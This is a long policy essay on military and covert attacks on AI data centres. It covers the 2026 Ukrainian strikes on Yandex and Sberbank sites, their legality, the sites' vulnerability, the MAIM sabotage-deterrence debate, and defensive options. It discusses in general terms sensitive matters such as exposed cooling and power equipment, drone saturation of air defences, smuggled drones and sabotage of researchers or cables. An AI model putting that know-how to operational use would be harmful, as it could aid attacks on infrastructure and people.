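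The strikes left Russians unable to call taxis, make payments, order deliveries or check their email, because banks, shops and news sites all relied on Yandex's servers. Some courts reportedly had to cancel or postpone hearings. Yandex had practised shutting down one of its six main data centres and moving the work to the others, but it had not prepared to lose three in four days, and its cloud service ran out of spare capacity after the third strike.

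Most services came back within weeks. In November Yandex said it had restored 97.16% of its cloud customers' data but could not recover the other 2.84%, because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had kept no backups on the platform (Meduza, *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data*, 2026). Repairing the buildings will take longer. The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) says that the sites hit in October held roughly 11% of Russia's data centre capacity, and cites a newspaper report that full repairs could take up to six months. Other experts expected them to take months or even years.

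Russian AI work suffered too. Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers for training neural networks, including the most powerful, Chervonenkis. The third was in Vladimir. All three run on Nvidia A100 chips, which export controls make hard for Russia to replace. When Yandex introduced the machines in 2021, they had fewer than 4,000 of these chips between them, equivalent to roughly 1,200 H100s, or less than a thousandth of the capacity of Colossus 2. Yandex may have added chips since, but Chervonenkis fell from 19th in the world rankings into the second hundred as sanctions made upgrades difficult.

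Russian companies then began looking for capacity abroad, especially in Kazakhstan. The Russian government has also considered placing AI data centres in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*, an article by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media that cites Russian reports. The government has until now insisted on keeping data in Russia, which made the losses worse.

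### Was Russian AI the target?

*Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story published by KSL, described the Sberbank strike as one of a series "appearing to target Moscow's ambitions to develop Russian artificial intelligence capabilities". The Council on Foreign Relations instead described Ukraine's attack on Yandex as retaliation for the strikes on Ukrainian data centres.

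Ukraine's explanation supports the second reading. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, reports that Ukraine called the attacks retaliation, and places them in a wider campaign against the infrastructure of Russia's biggest businesses. Kanchwala, in *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*, reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky did not claim responsibility for the first strikes but said that "we always respond in mirror-like fashion".

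The timing is even stronger evidence that stopping Russian AI was not Ukraine's main motive. Yandex's supercomputers appeared in public rankings in 2021, before the full-scale invasion, and Ukrainian drones had reached an oil refinery in Ryazan region by 2024. Ukraine could probably have attacked Sasovo much earlier if it had been eager to stop Russian AI, but it waited until Russia had been bombing Ukrainian data centres for two weeks.

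It is also uncertain whether Ukraine was aiming at the supercomputers in the first strike. The Sasovo data centre occupies former premises of Sasta, a machine-tool maker that supplies defence firms, and Meduza could not tell whether the factory or the data centre was the intended target. Ukraine's other targets around the time of the Kaluga strike included a research institute for missile launch complexes and a factory making ingredients for missile fuel. Later in October, its drones also went after a data centre belonging to Russia's tax service, which would be an unlikely target in a campaign against AI.

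The Sberbank site in Balakovo is the best evidence for Reuters' reading. ta3's *Útok na najväčšie dátové centrum v Rusku* (2026) reports a deputy head of the bank as saying that the attack had not disrupted operations, which is unsurprising because the buildings were still under construction. An attacker who only wanted to interrupt services would have had better targets. The Associated Press calls the site an AI hub, and President Putin has made AI central to his plans for reviving the economy.

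But Ukraine had other reasons to hit Balakovo. NV's *Ukrainian drones strike Sberbank mega data center in Saratov Oblast* reports that the same raid targeted energy infrastructure next to the site. Радио Свобода's *Дроны атаковали дата-центр Сбербанка и металлургический завод в Балакове* reports that drones also attacked a local steelworks that night, when Ukraine sent more than 900 drones against Russia. The regional governor said the raid killed one person in the city and damaged several homes, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). Sberbank is also majority state-owned, so expensive damage to its data centre hurts the Russian state financially.

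When Ukraine bombed the warehouses of Russia's biggest online retailer, the presidential adviser Mykhailo Podolyak told DW that stopping military goods was only one of the reasons. He said disrupting such a large business would also hurt the state-owned banks that had lent it money.

The two readings are partly compatible. Reprisal explains why Ukraine started attacking data centres in October, and economic pressure explains most of the targets. AI may have been one reason Ukraine chose Balakovo, and possibly Sasovo. Even if it was, Ukraine would have been weakening an enemy that was already bombing it every night. Russia has less than a thousandth of Colossus 2's capacity, so it is not close to a decisive advantage, and there is no sign that Ukraine thought it was.

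Visibility mattered mainly because it could help an attacker aim. In September employees at Sasovo had shown off their equipment and said where they worked, which could have helped Ukraine's planners, though Yandex had been there since 2014. Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that the company has since opened "secret availability zones". The Record's *Russia orders Yandex to scrub maps and images of strategic oil refinery* reports that a Russian court had earlier ordered Yandex to remove maps and images of a large oil refinery because of repeated drone attacks. Ukraine already knows why Russia's refineries matter, so the court was presumably trying to make this one harder to hit.

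### When the law allows an attack

In wartime, armed forces may attack only military objectives. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which binds Russia and Ukraine, defines these as objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. Iran and the United States have not ratified the protocol, but most governments regard this test as binding on everyone.

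A data centre that processes drone video for an army meets the test for a lawful target, unlike one that only handles taxi bookings. Many sites do both military and civilian work. Military use can make a shared building a lawful target, but the attacker must still take precautions and must call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Lawyers disagree about how to count lost data in this comparison, partly because they disagree about whether data is an "object".

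Russia's claim about Ukrainian data centres would justify attacking them if it were true of each site. Retaliation alone would not justify Ukraine's strikes, because the same protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine would have to show that Yandex's sites contributed to Russian military action. Putin has ordered private data centres to reserve 10% of their capacity for the state, and Ukraine's case would be stronger for any site where the army used some of that capacity. Iran's list of American companies has a similar weakness, since a company's nationality does not make its buildings lawful targets. The Pentagon has bought cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle since 2022, which could make particular halls military objectives, but not everything the four companies own.

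The UN Charter allows states to use force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval. Training an AI model is not an armed attack, so a preventive attack on a data centre in peacetime would be legal only with the Council's approval. A government that feared for its survival might ignore this, as Israel did at Osirak, but it would struggle to win other states' support.

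### Why these sites are hard to defend

The Council on Foreign Relations identifies data centres' size, fixed locations and interdependent systems as weaknesses. An average data centre covers about 100,000 square feet, and Kaluga is fourteen times that size. The owner cannot move a site this big when a threat appears, so air defences can protect it only if they are always there, and a large country has many other places to protect. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told the Associated Press that Russia does not have enough air defence to cover its territory, according to Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026).

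Even good defences can fail against large numbers of drones. If defenders have a 95% chance of shooting down each drone, independently of the others, they have only about an 8% chance of stopping all the drones in an attack of fifty. On average, two or three would get through.

A few drones can be enough to shut down a data hall, because chips need constant power and cooling, and the transformers and cooling equipment usually stand in the open. A small explosion there can stop a hall full of undamaged chips, and fire and water can then ruin some of them, as AWS found. The Associated Press writes that a drone with a relatively light load of explosives can do lasting damage.

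Backup systems help less than their owners might expect, because engineers design them mainly for accidents. An enemy can deliberately disable three sites in four days, which accidents seldom do. A cloud company can move some customers' work to another region, but the owner of the world's largest training cluster has no spare cluster of the same size.

Still, a site that is easy to damage may not be worth a war. By the earlier calculation, if repairs take six months, an attacker that feared a shift in power would prevent only about 2.5% of its expected loss. Repairs at the Gulf sites have taken longer, and a cluster built from scarce chips might take longer still, but a rich owner with access to new chips would probably restore it within a year or two. Ukraine could accept a short delay because it was already at war and wanted to cause disruption that autumn, but a country at peace would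 have to want the delay enough to start a war for it.

Distance also affects how a rival could attack. Iran's targets were in neighbouring countries, and Ukraine's were within range of its ordinary long-range drones. China would need missiles or bombers to strike Memphis from its own territory, and American commanders might mistake these for the start of a nuclear attack. It could instead smuggle drones into the United States. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian airbases as far away as Siberia with drones hidden in lorries inside Russia. That method might let a rival hit a distant cluster and deny responsibility, at least for a while, so covert sabotage and physical strikes are less distinct than they seem.

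### The clusters that nobody has bombed

The largest AI clusters are in the United States, and China's largest known ones are several times the size of Kaluga. None of the attacks reported in 2026 was on Colossus 2, New Carlisle or Horinger. A state might hide arson or a damaged transformer at one of these sites, but it could not have hidden a missile strike on Memphis or Inner Mongolia.

Attackers have hit sites much smaller than these clusters, in countries at war or their neighbours. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, that size and visibility are enough to provoke an attack. If they were, these clusters should have been among the first targets.

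The absence of attacks is much weaker evidence against the version of the claim in which a rival attacks because it fears permanent defeat. China and the United States are at peace and don't bomb each other's refineries or shipyards, so the clusters would be protected whether or not Beijing found them alarming. The clusters also serve ordinary customers, and nobody has shown that a rival government sees any one of them as a bid for domination. If a government did see a cluster that way and still didn't attack, that would be much better evidence of restraint.

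Nuclear weapons only partly explain the lack of physical attacks on Colossus 2. Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal and Ukraine has none, yet Ukraine bombed data centres deep inside Russia and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. A threat to use them over a damaged data centre would be hard to believe. In the model of preventive war, an attacker also has to weigh the harm it would suffer by starting a war, but Ukraine was already at war. Nuclear weapons probably protect Colossus 2 mainly by making China and the United States afraid to start a war with each other.

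That protection would weaken if the United States and China fought over something else, such as Taiwan. Either country's clusters could then be lawful military objectives if they helped its armed forces choose targets. Each side might still spare the other's home territory to keep the war limited, as the United States did when it refrained from bombing China during the Korean War. But such restraint might not last long after the first attack, since strikes on one side's data centres in the war between Russia and Ukraine spread to the other side's in about two weeks.

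American clusters abroad have less protection. Stargate UAE is close to an American base and within range of Iranian missiles, and the UAE has no nuclear weapons. A rival could attack it without striking American soil, and might hope that the United States would respond less forcefully than to an attack on Tennessee.

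## The claim that the threat of sabotage keeps the peace

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the idea that governments will not bid for AI dominance if they all know that rivals would sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer it partly as a prediction, because they think states already have the motive and the means for sabotage, and partly as advice on making the resulting standoff safer.

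### Acting before the feared event

The threat follows what they call an escalation ladder. It rises from spying and covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to bombing, which they treat as a last resort, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sees two advantages in starting with mild measures. The builder gets a chance to stop before anyone does serious harm, and the attacker finds out whether those measures are enough.

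The name plays on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which both superpowers had a secure second strike. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to AGI, shows why that ability discourages a first strike. Suppose a strike has a probability π of destroying the enemy's arsenal. Success wins a prize worth V, failure brings retaliation that costs D, and the attempt costs I either way. The attacker breaks even when

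V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 1,000, I is 10 and the strike has a one-in-ten chance of success, the prize would have to be worth 9,100. If the chance were nine in ten, a prize worth about 122 would be enough. The model assumes that the winner of a race to AGI, if it can control the AGI, dominates the loser completely. The loser then can't retaliate, so the threat of later punishment can't restrain the leader.

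MAIM is an attempt to solve this problem by moving the threatened action earlier. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM rivals would act before the superintelligence existed, so they would have to decide based on a forecast.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable. They think MAIM clearly lacks four of them: an unmistakable red line, a clear view of the approaching danger, knowledge of who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three, including whether an attack would succeed.

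Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in AI Frontiers that critics were judging MAIM by the wrong standard. They argued that a builder can fear sabotage without knowing who would commit it, and that the saboteur doesn't need to survive a first strike. Both points are right, but they don't settle where the red line is or how likely sabotage is to succeed. Those questions matter more when rivals must carry out the threat early. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but a government trying to prevent superintelligence has to judge how close a rival is to building it.

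Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. He and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

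### Three steps and their odds

Oscar Delaney, writing for IAPS, later broke the prediction into three claims:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence.
2. China therefore attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months.
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

He gives the first claim about a 70% chance of being true, and the second and third about 60% each if the claims before them are true. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM will slow AI as predicted.

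The same figures imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That would not always mean war, since the Americans might carry on behind better defences, but it is a high risk for a scheme whose purpose is stability. Delaney's second claim also requires an actual attack, so his estimate leaves out the outcome MAIM's supporters most want, in which the threat alone is enough.

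### China expects to lose its power

The size of the gap between the two countries matters more than which crosses some threshold first. Wildeford and Delaney observed in 2025 that China was only about six months behind, which hardly suggests that domination is near. A defender of MAIM replied beneath their article that a short delay could become a large gap if AI took over AI research. If progress became ten times faster, for example, six months would equal five years at the old pace. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who expect a similar speed-up, and argue that governments cannot base their security on the companies being wrong.

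That gives Chinese leaders good reason to consider the possibility, but it may not convince them. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models can grow into superintelligence. According to Mazarr, most reports say Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which using AI well matters as much as inventing it. Chinese leaders may also share Fearon's doubt that any AI could prevent nuclear retaliation. Delaney's 70% is a forecast of what they will believe as AI improves, and it looks rather high given how little they have said publicly that supports it.

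Russia might have more reason to act than China because it has little hope of competing in AI, so it would lose less by disrupting the AI race. Hendrycks and Khoja think a country in that position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Most of the debate concerns China, but a deal between the United States and China would not remove this danger.

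### China attacks

Delaney lists what China might do, from the most likely to the least. It could attack training runs through the internet, or pay American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables and damage grid connections. It could assassinate leading researchers or fire conventional missiles. At the extreme, it could use nuclear weapons against AI sites, or explode them high in the atmosphere to wreck electronics across the country with an electromagnetic pulse.

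A state that threatens sabotage would also have to decide when to act. AI improves a little at a time, so a builder can advance in steps that each look too small to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at the intelligence recursion, when AI takes over AI research. Abecassis thinks this is about as late as anyone could draw it. A model that is good at programming is also useful for AI research, so there is no clear point at which an ordinary product becomes a forbidden one. Developers can also make a model considerably more capable after its main training ends.

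Abecassis also finds circular reasoning in the original paper. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that the threat of sabotage would let states demand inspections. But if a government needs inspectors to find out whether a rival has crossed the line, it has no credible threat to make until the inspectors are inside. Until then, it could only threaten to sabotage something else, such as ordinary AI projects or property unrelated to AI, and the rival could reasonably call that blackmail. Arnold also doubts that either country could follow the other's progress closely enough.

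Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still work. American generals have indicated they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russia, which does not know exactly which flight into NATO airspace would get a jet shot down and is probably more careful as a result. He adds that China could show its limits by starting with small attacks and leaving time to negotiate.

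The nuclear example is a problem for MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same policy, from the 2018 US nuclear posture review, as a reason China might not dare to sabotage American AI. If the policy protects power stations, it presumably also protects the ones that supply a cluster. Vague threats also work best against familiar acts. Everyone would recognise a national blackout, but experts inside an AI company may disagree about whether its research has become autonomous.

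Even a determined attacker might lack the means. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to any plan to destroy a country's whole AI industry by force. Stopping a single training run would take far fewer strikes, and Hendrycks and Khoja point to weaknesses that an attacker could exploit without missiles, such as poor security at the laboratories and chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. But the owner could restart the work at another site. The attacker would then have to keep attacking, and the number of targets would grow towards the hundreds Mazarr describes.

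### The United States backs down

Delaney expects most Americans to care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world with AI. He also thinks China would probably offer to slow its own work, because sabotaging American projects while racing ahead would invite escalation. But a president might think China was bluffing, since many of its past "final warnings" came to little, or might refuse to negotiate for fear of looking weak.

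Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubted that the threat would give a builder much reason to stop. A state that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival destroyed the project, so it may as well try. Some invented numbers show how serious this is. Suppose that success would be worth 100 to the builder, that the project costs 2, and that sabotage has a probability s of stopping it. The builder can expect

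100(1 − s) − 2

This is above zero unless s is more than 98%, and no known form of sabotage is that reliable. If the rival also did 50 units of further harm whenever it stopped the project, the builder would give up once s passed about 65%.

Strategists call the first kind of threat deterrence by denial, because it makes the project likely to fail, and the second deterrence by punishment. Abecassis thinks denial would be too weak and that MAIM would have to rely on punishment, which is much more likely to lead to war. In war games he knew of, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly. Both kept advancing, but more slowly, and he had not yet seen even physical strikes stop AI development in a game.

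The threat of sabotage could also speed up the race to superintelligence. Mazarr points out that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the strike, so both sides would have a reason to hurry. Wildeford and Delaney also consider the possibility that China would race while threatening sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a builder that refused to stop. The builder would have to divert money from research to protection. If it kept strengthening its defences after several warnings, other states would have good evidence of its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but it is much less reassuring as an account of how to keep the peace, since those steps might include war.

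A public exchange in 2026 offers some evidence of how China would respond as a target. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security wrote the centre's August report, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). According to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), the report recommends that the United States rehearse how and when it might intervene to keep China from developing AGI. At an online event in September, Stokes discussed options ranging from diplomacy to strikes on Chinese data centres, and admitted that such actions could draw the two countries into all-out war.

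Hu Xijin (2026) replied in *若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war. Hu used to edit the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. He proposed attacking American bases and data centres in Asia, and firing an intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead at the American mainland. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible.

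Hu is retired and speaks only for himself. He also had a reason to sound fierce, because he thought Washington might attack if it expected no response from China. But his reply is the opposite of what Delaney's third claim requires. If Chinese officials agree with him, an attack on Horinger would bring retaliation rather than a slower AI programme, and American leaders might well react the same way to an attack on Memphis.

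### If only missiles are left

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, worry about what would happen if cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working. A national project might use large numbers of AI systems to fix its security flaws, and better surveillance to catch saboteurs. Its rivals would then have few threats left except missile strikes. They might wrongly conclude that a particular building housed a secret training run, and fire on it to keep their threat credible. For now, AI makes hacking cheaper, as the tests on Zero Energy showed, but defenders can use the same models, so this danger could arrive sooner than it seems.

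Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any success MAIM has to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips keep reducing the need for huge clusters, and attacks on clusters do little to stop that progress. They add that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. A government that did not take the threat seriously could provoke an attack without meaning to. They don't reject deterrence, because a race without it could also end in nuclear war, and they cannot say which risk is greater.

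Abecassis would change MAIM by drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals can observe both more easily than a model's abilities, and they would have more time to respond. However, everyone would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI. He also suggests combining threats with inducements, such as a credible promise to share those benefits.

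His colleagues Barnett and Scher write that, for any such scheme to work, states must be able to detect and stop a dangerous project faster than its builder can secretly finish it. They suggest that countries could give each other more time by dismantling some data centres and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922.

Abecassis's change would greatly alter the risk to a large, visible cluster. A huge cluster used to answer customers' questions breaks no rule if the forbidden act is autonomous AI research. But if the forbidden act is gathering too many chips in one place, building the cluster breaks the rule whatever its purpose, and seeing it would be enough to identify a violation.

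### Whether a cluster should be easy to hit

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang criticise the desert compound because rivals could easily see and attack it. Yet they also advise states to build data centres in remote places and open them to inspection, which would seem to produce the same kind of compound.

They favor remote sites because an attack there would kill fewer people. Cold War planners kept missile silos away from cities for a similar reason. Inspections would let rivals see that they had no need to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM keeps rival projects "visible and vulnerable to each other". On this view, exposure is a problem for the builder of the desert compound because it lets others stop a bid for dominance, so a builder with ordinary aims should have much less to fear from it.

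The advice is therefore consistent if rivals can tell one kind of builder from the other, but from outside they often can't. In the earlier example of a suspected secret project, striking was worthwhile whenever the chance that the project existed was above one in four. Suppose a remote site halves the harm to the attacker, because fewer deaths lead to a milder response. Striking is then worthwhile whenever that chance is above one in eight. Remoteness alone would therefore make a mistaken attack more likely, though less deadly. To offset this, a builder who moves to the desert needs inspections that at least halve its rival's estimate of the chance that a secret project exists.

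Inspections also go out of date, as Israel feared at Osirak. A cluster's owner can change its use by running different software, far faster than Iraq could have changed the use of a reactor. An inspection in March would give little assurance about June unless the inspectors stayed or left behind equipment that could monitor the chips.

Exposure can be dangerous even when nobody suspects a bid for dominance. Iran and Ukraine attacked data centres because they were at war, and a site that is easy to reach is a convenient target for such an attacker, whatever its owner intends. In peacetime a rival needs some other motive, and fear of dominance is the motive on which MAIM is based. Exposure mostly makes it easier to act on a motive that already exists.

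Under MAIM, owners would also have to accept considerable vulnerability. Delaney writes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race might oppose the highest level of cybersecurity at AI laboratories, so that rivals could watch the work and be less tempted to use missiles. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney suggested that states might agree to keep their computing power centralised even after they no longer needed to. Either policy would probably be hard for a company to justify to its shareholders or for a president to justify to Congress.

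Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to hide, disperse and harden their own so that an attack would achieve little. He expects hardening to reduce tension, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja would treat it as a warning sign if the builder had also refused to negotiate. The effect probably depends on what the rival expects from the AI. A government that expects useful software can ignore the hardening, but one that expects a decisive weapon has a reason to attack before the builder finishes it.

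### Whether MAIM already exists

In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that states were already approaching a situation like nuclear deterrence. Events since then fit that description poorly.

Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly threatened to sabotage the other's AI projects. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still called for a national AI deterrence strategy to fill "a significant gap" in American policy. This strategy would threaten sanctions and diplomatic consequences against states that stole American models or attacked American AI infrastructure, so it would deter the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

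The builders have not behaved as if they feared sabotage either. The largest clusters have kept growing, and the American government now openly says it intends to win a race for "Super Intelligence". Anthropic, a leading AI company, publishes figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, which show its progress towards the line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose. In April 2025 Abecassis asked why nobody could yet see threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI, beyond controls on chip exports, and the question still applies at the end of 2026.

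MAIM's defenders could answer that no project has come close enough to superintelligence to provoke sabotage, or that the sabotage has been secret. Either may be true. If no project has come close enough, MAIM is a forecast and does not yet describe how states behave. If the sabotage has been secret, it may have slowed some projects, but it cannot have deterred builders who did not know about it.

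Iran is a better test of whether force makes a government give up a project. Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear programme. By November 2026, the United States and Israel had neither destroyed Iran's nuclear facilities nor coerced it into negotiating the programme away, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Iran has no nuclear weapons and is much weaker than the countries that bombed it. If it has held out, a nuclear-armed power seems unlikely to give in after milder attacks. The comparison is limited because Iran's leaders may think they need the programme to survive, whereas the United States could stop racing and remain a great power, especially if China stopped too.

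The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 offers some support for MAIM. Perry World House notes that Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan in a conflict that lasted only days. Nuclear-armed states can evidently exchange conventional strikes without starting a nuclear war. But India was responding to a terrorist attack in Kashmir, so its strikes are weak evidence about whether a state would risk as much to stop a training run.

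The wartime attacks on data centres in 2026 don't fit MAIM well, because they were not attempts to stop a bid for superintelligence. They do support the prediction by Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, that huge AI campuses will become high-value targets. But a site can be an attractive target in wartime without the threat of attack restraining anyone's AI programme in peacetime.

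Hendrycks and Khoja also argued that states would not hurry to let others verify their AI work without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage could provide one. China and the United States have at least begun to talk, though neither has publicly threatened sabotage. Their presidents discussed AI safeguards in May 2026, and officials then prepared a first formal dialogue on AI safety for mid-September, 蕃新聞 reported. AI was also a subject of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House that month, according to Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). One planned topic for the dialogue was AI-enabled cyberattacks, a danger both governments already face regardless of who leads the race to superintelligence.

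## What the builder can do to lower the risk

A rival deciding whether to attack a cluster has to consider whether the attack would work, what it would suffer in return, and what would happen if it left the cluster alone. The builder and its government can influence all three. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller calls the corresponding approaches "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward". Most countries would combine them, but some of the measures work against each other.

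### Protecting the cluster

The builder pays for most protection in advance, whether or not anyone attacks. Mueller warns that protecting only part of an AI industry may achieve little, because an attacker can attack whatever remains exposed. A concrete roof does not stop a hacker, and neither a roof nor a secure network protects researchers from bribery or assassination.

Building the cluster deep underground would be the most ambitious defence against missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. If an ordinary site takes about two years to build, as at Horinger, an underground one would take six to ten.

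Nobody is known to have buried a cluster of this size, so other figures are only a rough check. Miller (2026), in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*, writes that the drone strikes on Amazon's sites revived interest in underground data centres, which he calls an expensive solution. Semafor's *Corporations dig deeper using bunkers to secure data* reports a price of $45 million for a bunker with four floors for servers and eleven of living quarters, but that bunker is tiny beside a frontier cluster.

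The cost of burying a large site is better estimated by starting from what it costs to build above ground. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (2025) puts the price of building and equipping a 500-megawatt site with its own power supply at $25–30 billion, or roughly $55 billion for a gigawatt. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that computing equipment accounts for the large majority of such spending, and chips cost the same underground. If equipment makes up 70% of the gigawatt site's cost, everything else costs about $16 billion, and burial would have to make that part sixteen times as expensive for the total to reach $300 billion. The $300 billion estimate therefore looks too high for one gigawatt, though it could be right for a campus several times that size. By comparison, just over $500 billion has gone into all the new AI data centres in the United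 States, according to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026).

The delay in opening a bunker is a stronger objection than its price. In Carnegie's financial model, opening a 100-megawatt American site a year late costs more than $500 million, which is worse than a doubling of electricity prices. At that rate, a gigawatt site that opened four to eight years late would lose at least $20–40 billion. Competitors would keep building in the meantime, and if the largest site's capacity kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than a hundredfold in four years. That pace may not last, but even at a much slower one, the bunker would open far smaller than the largest competing sites.

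Hiding a cluster under the sea would be harder still. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider a secret training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, slightly more than Horinger has. Power and cooling would be manageable, but engineers in a large training run constantly have to reseat connectors and clean optical fibres by hand. Servers in Microsoft's test capsule off Orkney failed about an eighth as often as similar equipment on land, but nobody could repair the ones that did fail. A rich state could install many spare parts and accept long delays, but Teague and colleagues think it would more probably go underground or disguise the site as a factory.

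An undersea cluster would also be a good target for a saboteur. Sound from ordinary underwater loudspeakers can disrupt hard drives, and the explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022 showed how hard it is to find out who attacked something on the seabed.

Dispersing a cluster is a cheaper way to discourage an attack than burying it. A tenth of Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations in about a month, by the rough method used earlier for Horinger. If the owner divided its chips among ten distant sites, an attacker would have to destroy all ten to prevent a run of that size. If it had an independent 80% chance of success at each site, its chance of destroying them all would be about 11%. The owner would need guards and power connections at every site, and training one very large model across the sites would have to rely on slower links.

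Spare capacity makes a successful strike less useful to the attacker. On the earlier figures, a strike that causes a two-year delay spares the attacker about a tenth of the loss it fears. If the owner could move the work elsewhere within a month, the same strike would spare the attacker only about 0.4% of that loss. A full backup for a gigawatt cluster would cost about another $50 billion, but the owner could rent it out under contracts that allow the chips to be reclaimed in an emergency.

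Model weights are much cheaper to duplicate than the hardware, though each copy is another one that thieves could steal. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that a national project needs a new data centre because security can't be "bolted on later". That is sensible advice against spies, but putting the project at one new site would also give an attacker a single target.

Air defences make most sense for sites near a hostile border, although even good ones may let a few drones through.

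### When protection looks like preparation

A rival may see a cluster built in a bunker as a sign that the builder expects to do something that would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja, in AI Frontiers, therefore advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation.

A rival that is unsure of the builder's aims might still attack a bunker before it is finished. In the earlier example, a strike did the attacker 0.1 units of harm but prevented 0.4 units if the builder had a secret project. Suppose the rival sees a 30% chance of such a project. Striking now has an expected value of 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.02. If the site will stay exposed and the rival expects to learn the truth within a year, it does better to wait and strike only if the project exists, which has an expected value of 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.09. But if the builder will have finished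 a bombproof roof by then, waiting is worth nothing, so the rival strikes now, despite a 70% chance that there is no secret project.

Slow construction adds to this danger, because the rival could watch the tunnelling for years and would know roughly when its chance to attack would end. Even a finished underground site may not be safe, as the American attack on Fordow showed.

Measures with no obvious completion date put less pressure on a rival to act early. A builder can gradually add spare capacity and improve its network security, and neither helps it attack anyone. Mueller finds resilience attractive for much the same reason. One approach he describes includes striking the rival's means of attack before it can use them. Such a strike would confirm the rival's fears, and Mueller warns that it could lead to a major war.

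Frelinger and Mueller propose AGI Rideout, a national strategy centred on resilience. It is inspired by developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they evolved. The strategy aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it down.

Resilience is attractive mainly because it could calm American leaders as well as Chinese ones. A government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to bomb the rival's cluster, or to build an alarming one itself. But resilience takes years to build, and Mueller acknowledges that private companies may resist the loss of efficiency. It would also do little to reassure leaders convinced that a rival was months away from superintelligence.

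### Threatening retaliation

Threats of retaliation require no changes to the cluster, and they cost less in advance because the United States already pays for armed forces meant to deter China. They work best against a large strike whose origin is obvious. Mueller thinks the American and Chinese nuclear arsenals may do much to discourage such a strike.

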